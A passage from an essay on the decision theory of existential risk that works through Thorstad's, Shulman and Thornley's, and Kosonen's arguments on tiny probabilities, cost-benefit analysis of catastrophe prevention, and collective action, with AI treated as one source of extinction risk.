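Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point isn't small. Bostrom's calculation treats this reduction as an extra 10⁻⁸ chance that humanity survives for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so the risk in every century would have to be roughly 100,000 times lower than that. People alive today can do something about the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

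The correction is enormous if later centuries remain as dangerous as this one. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and somebody lowers it by 10⁻⁸ in this century alone. With a constant risk r, people who survive this century can expect (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four when r is 20%. Counting this century too, preventing extinction would save five billion expected lives, at a billion per century. Lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ therefore saves 50 expected lives, ten of them in this century, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

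Thorstad's second criticism is that longtermists often ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. Using one of its three models, a well-known study estimated that a $250 billion programme against engineered and natural diseases would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added an overall extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. People saved from a plague may soon die in another catastrophe, so pessimism about humanity's prospects weakens the longtermist case for removing any one danger.

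Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad mostly sets aside in this paper, existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If it fell to one in a million per century after this one, the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ would be worth about ten million lives, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. That value depends on something keeping humanity that safe for millions of years. If the risk fell only to 1% per century, the reduction would be worth about 1,000 lives.

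None of this affects the ten lives in the present century. They would be lost in an extinction no matter how long humanity might otherwise have lasted, so an argument based on them needs no assumption about the distant future.

### Ordinary cost-benefit rules

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, base their case for government spending on people now alive. They think the longtermist argument justifies too much, since it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Voters would not accept such a policy. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide on safety measures, and this method instead values a reduction in risk by what it is worth to the citizens who pay for it.

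They begin by estimating an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. At least five in nine people would die, which makes an American's own risk about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ord's 10% for AI is an estimate of existential catastrophe, however, and some of those catastrophes would leave most people alive, so the result may be too high even if his number is right.

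Suppose a programme removed one thousandth of that 1% risk. Each American's risk of death over the decade would fall by one in 100,000, which is ten times the one-in-a-million risk that people wear helmets and seat belts to avoid. Among 340 million Americans, the programme would prevent about 3,400 expected deaths. At $1 million per death, it would be worth up to $3.4 billion, or $10 per American. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to accept a minute chance of an astronomical benefit.

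The sum falls as the probability of extinction falls, as does any sum that counts only people now alive. If AI-caused extinction is the only danger, and the risk is the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, a programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would be worth about $170 million a decade to Americans.

Shulman and Thornley give concern for future generations a smaller role. Governments could also fund things that mainly benefit people not yet born, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, but only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

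Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate can support the same argument. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it prevents 83,000 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive, at about $12,000 each. That is three times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, but far below $1 million. The true cost would be higher, because the estimate covers a century and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in that period. The $12,000 figure also depends on the guess that $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred.

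### A donor, a government and a developer

These results suggest that a cutoff should apply to the decision somebody is making. A legislature voting on a $1 billion programme is deciding whether to reduce the risk by the full one in 100,000, and dividing that reduction by the number of taxpayers or civil servants would misdescribe its choice. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

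A donor with $10,000 controls only her own contribution. If she applies any cutoff above one in ten billion to what she alone can change, she should give the money to something other than AI safety. If she uses no cutoff, she can compare expected results. Counting only people now alive, her gift prevents about 0.8 expected deaths through AI safety and 2.5 through mosquito nets, so on these figures she should choose the nets unless she also gives some weight to future people.

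For a company that builds advanced AI, the relevant figure is the risk its own work adds. Unlike the victim in Pascal's mugging, who pays for a minute chance of doing good, the company exposes other people to a chance of harm. It can't excuse this by arguing that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is too small to matter, because adding that much risk amounts to 8,300 expected deaths in a population of 8.3 billion.

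A developer might answer that it adds no risk, because a competitor would otherwise build the same system. If five companies all reason this way, none of them counts as adding risk, even if together they have raised it from zero to 5%. A company could even claim credit for lowering the risk if its system were slightly safer than a competitor's. These claims depend on what competitors would otherwise have done, which outsiders can rarely check and the company has an interest in misjudging.

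### Judging people together

The same problem affects efforts to prevent a disaster. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers the argument that a person may ignore extinction because they are so unlikely to affect it. She replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to work.

Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each owned by a different person and each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

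1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.3%.

If every owner applies Buffon's cutoff to her own interceptor, nobody launches and everyone dies. Kosonen concludes that people in this position plausibly ought to consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of success. Airlines already take this approach. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a pilot who skips one training session or briefing will probably get away with it, but that people admire pilots who prepare diligently for emergencies they never expect to see.

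It is hard to explain why the group's probability should matter to somebody who controls only one interceptor. If everyone else launches, hers makes a difference only if all of theirs fail, so her chance of saving the world is about one in three million. If nobody else launches, her chance is one in 20,000. She never chooses between the group's 99.3% and zero. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's paper, raises this objection on behalf of people who judge acts purely by their effects on welfare. To count the group's probability, they would have to consider options they don't have.

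The commenter considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, which would rule out ignoring one's own interceptor. But an owner can't choose other people's rules, and following the ideal rule may do less good when others don't follow it. The other is evidential decision theory, which tells a person to choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the owners think alike, one owner's decision to launch is evidence that many others will launch too. The commenter doubts that this makes enough difference in practice without also counting similar people elsewhere in a vast multiverse.

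Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need either solution. A one-in-three-million chance of saving 8.3 billion people saves about 2,800 lives in expectation, so she launches regardless of what the others do. Only a person who ignores small probabilities has to decide whether to apply that rule to her own probability or the group's.

Counting many people's effects together wouldn't oblige anyone to pay Thornley's stranger. Either he can control the coin or he can't, so if a million people each gave him a wallet, the chance that he saved anyone would still be one in a bajillion. The interceptors' chances add up because one can succeed when another fails. Work on AI safety is probably somewhere in between, since different projects may succeed separately, but all of them could fail together if nobody can control very capable systems.

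A group's effect can also fall below a cutoff. Kosonen treats the one-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk from $1 billion of AI safety spending as non-negligible, but it is a tenth of Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000. At the same rate, a group would have to spend $10 billion to reach that cutoff.
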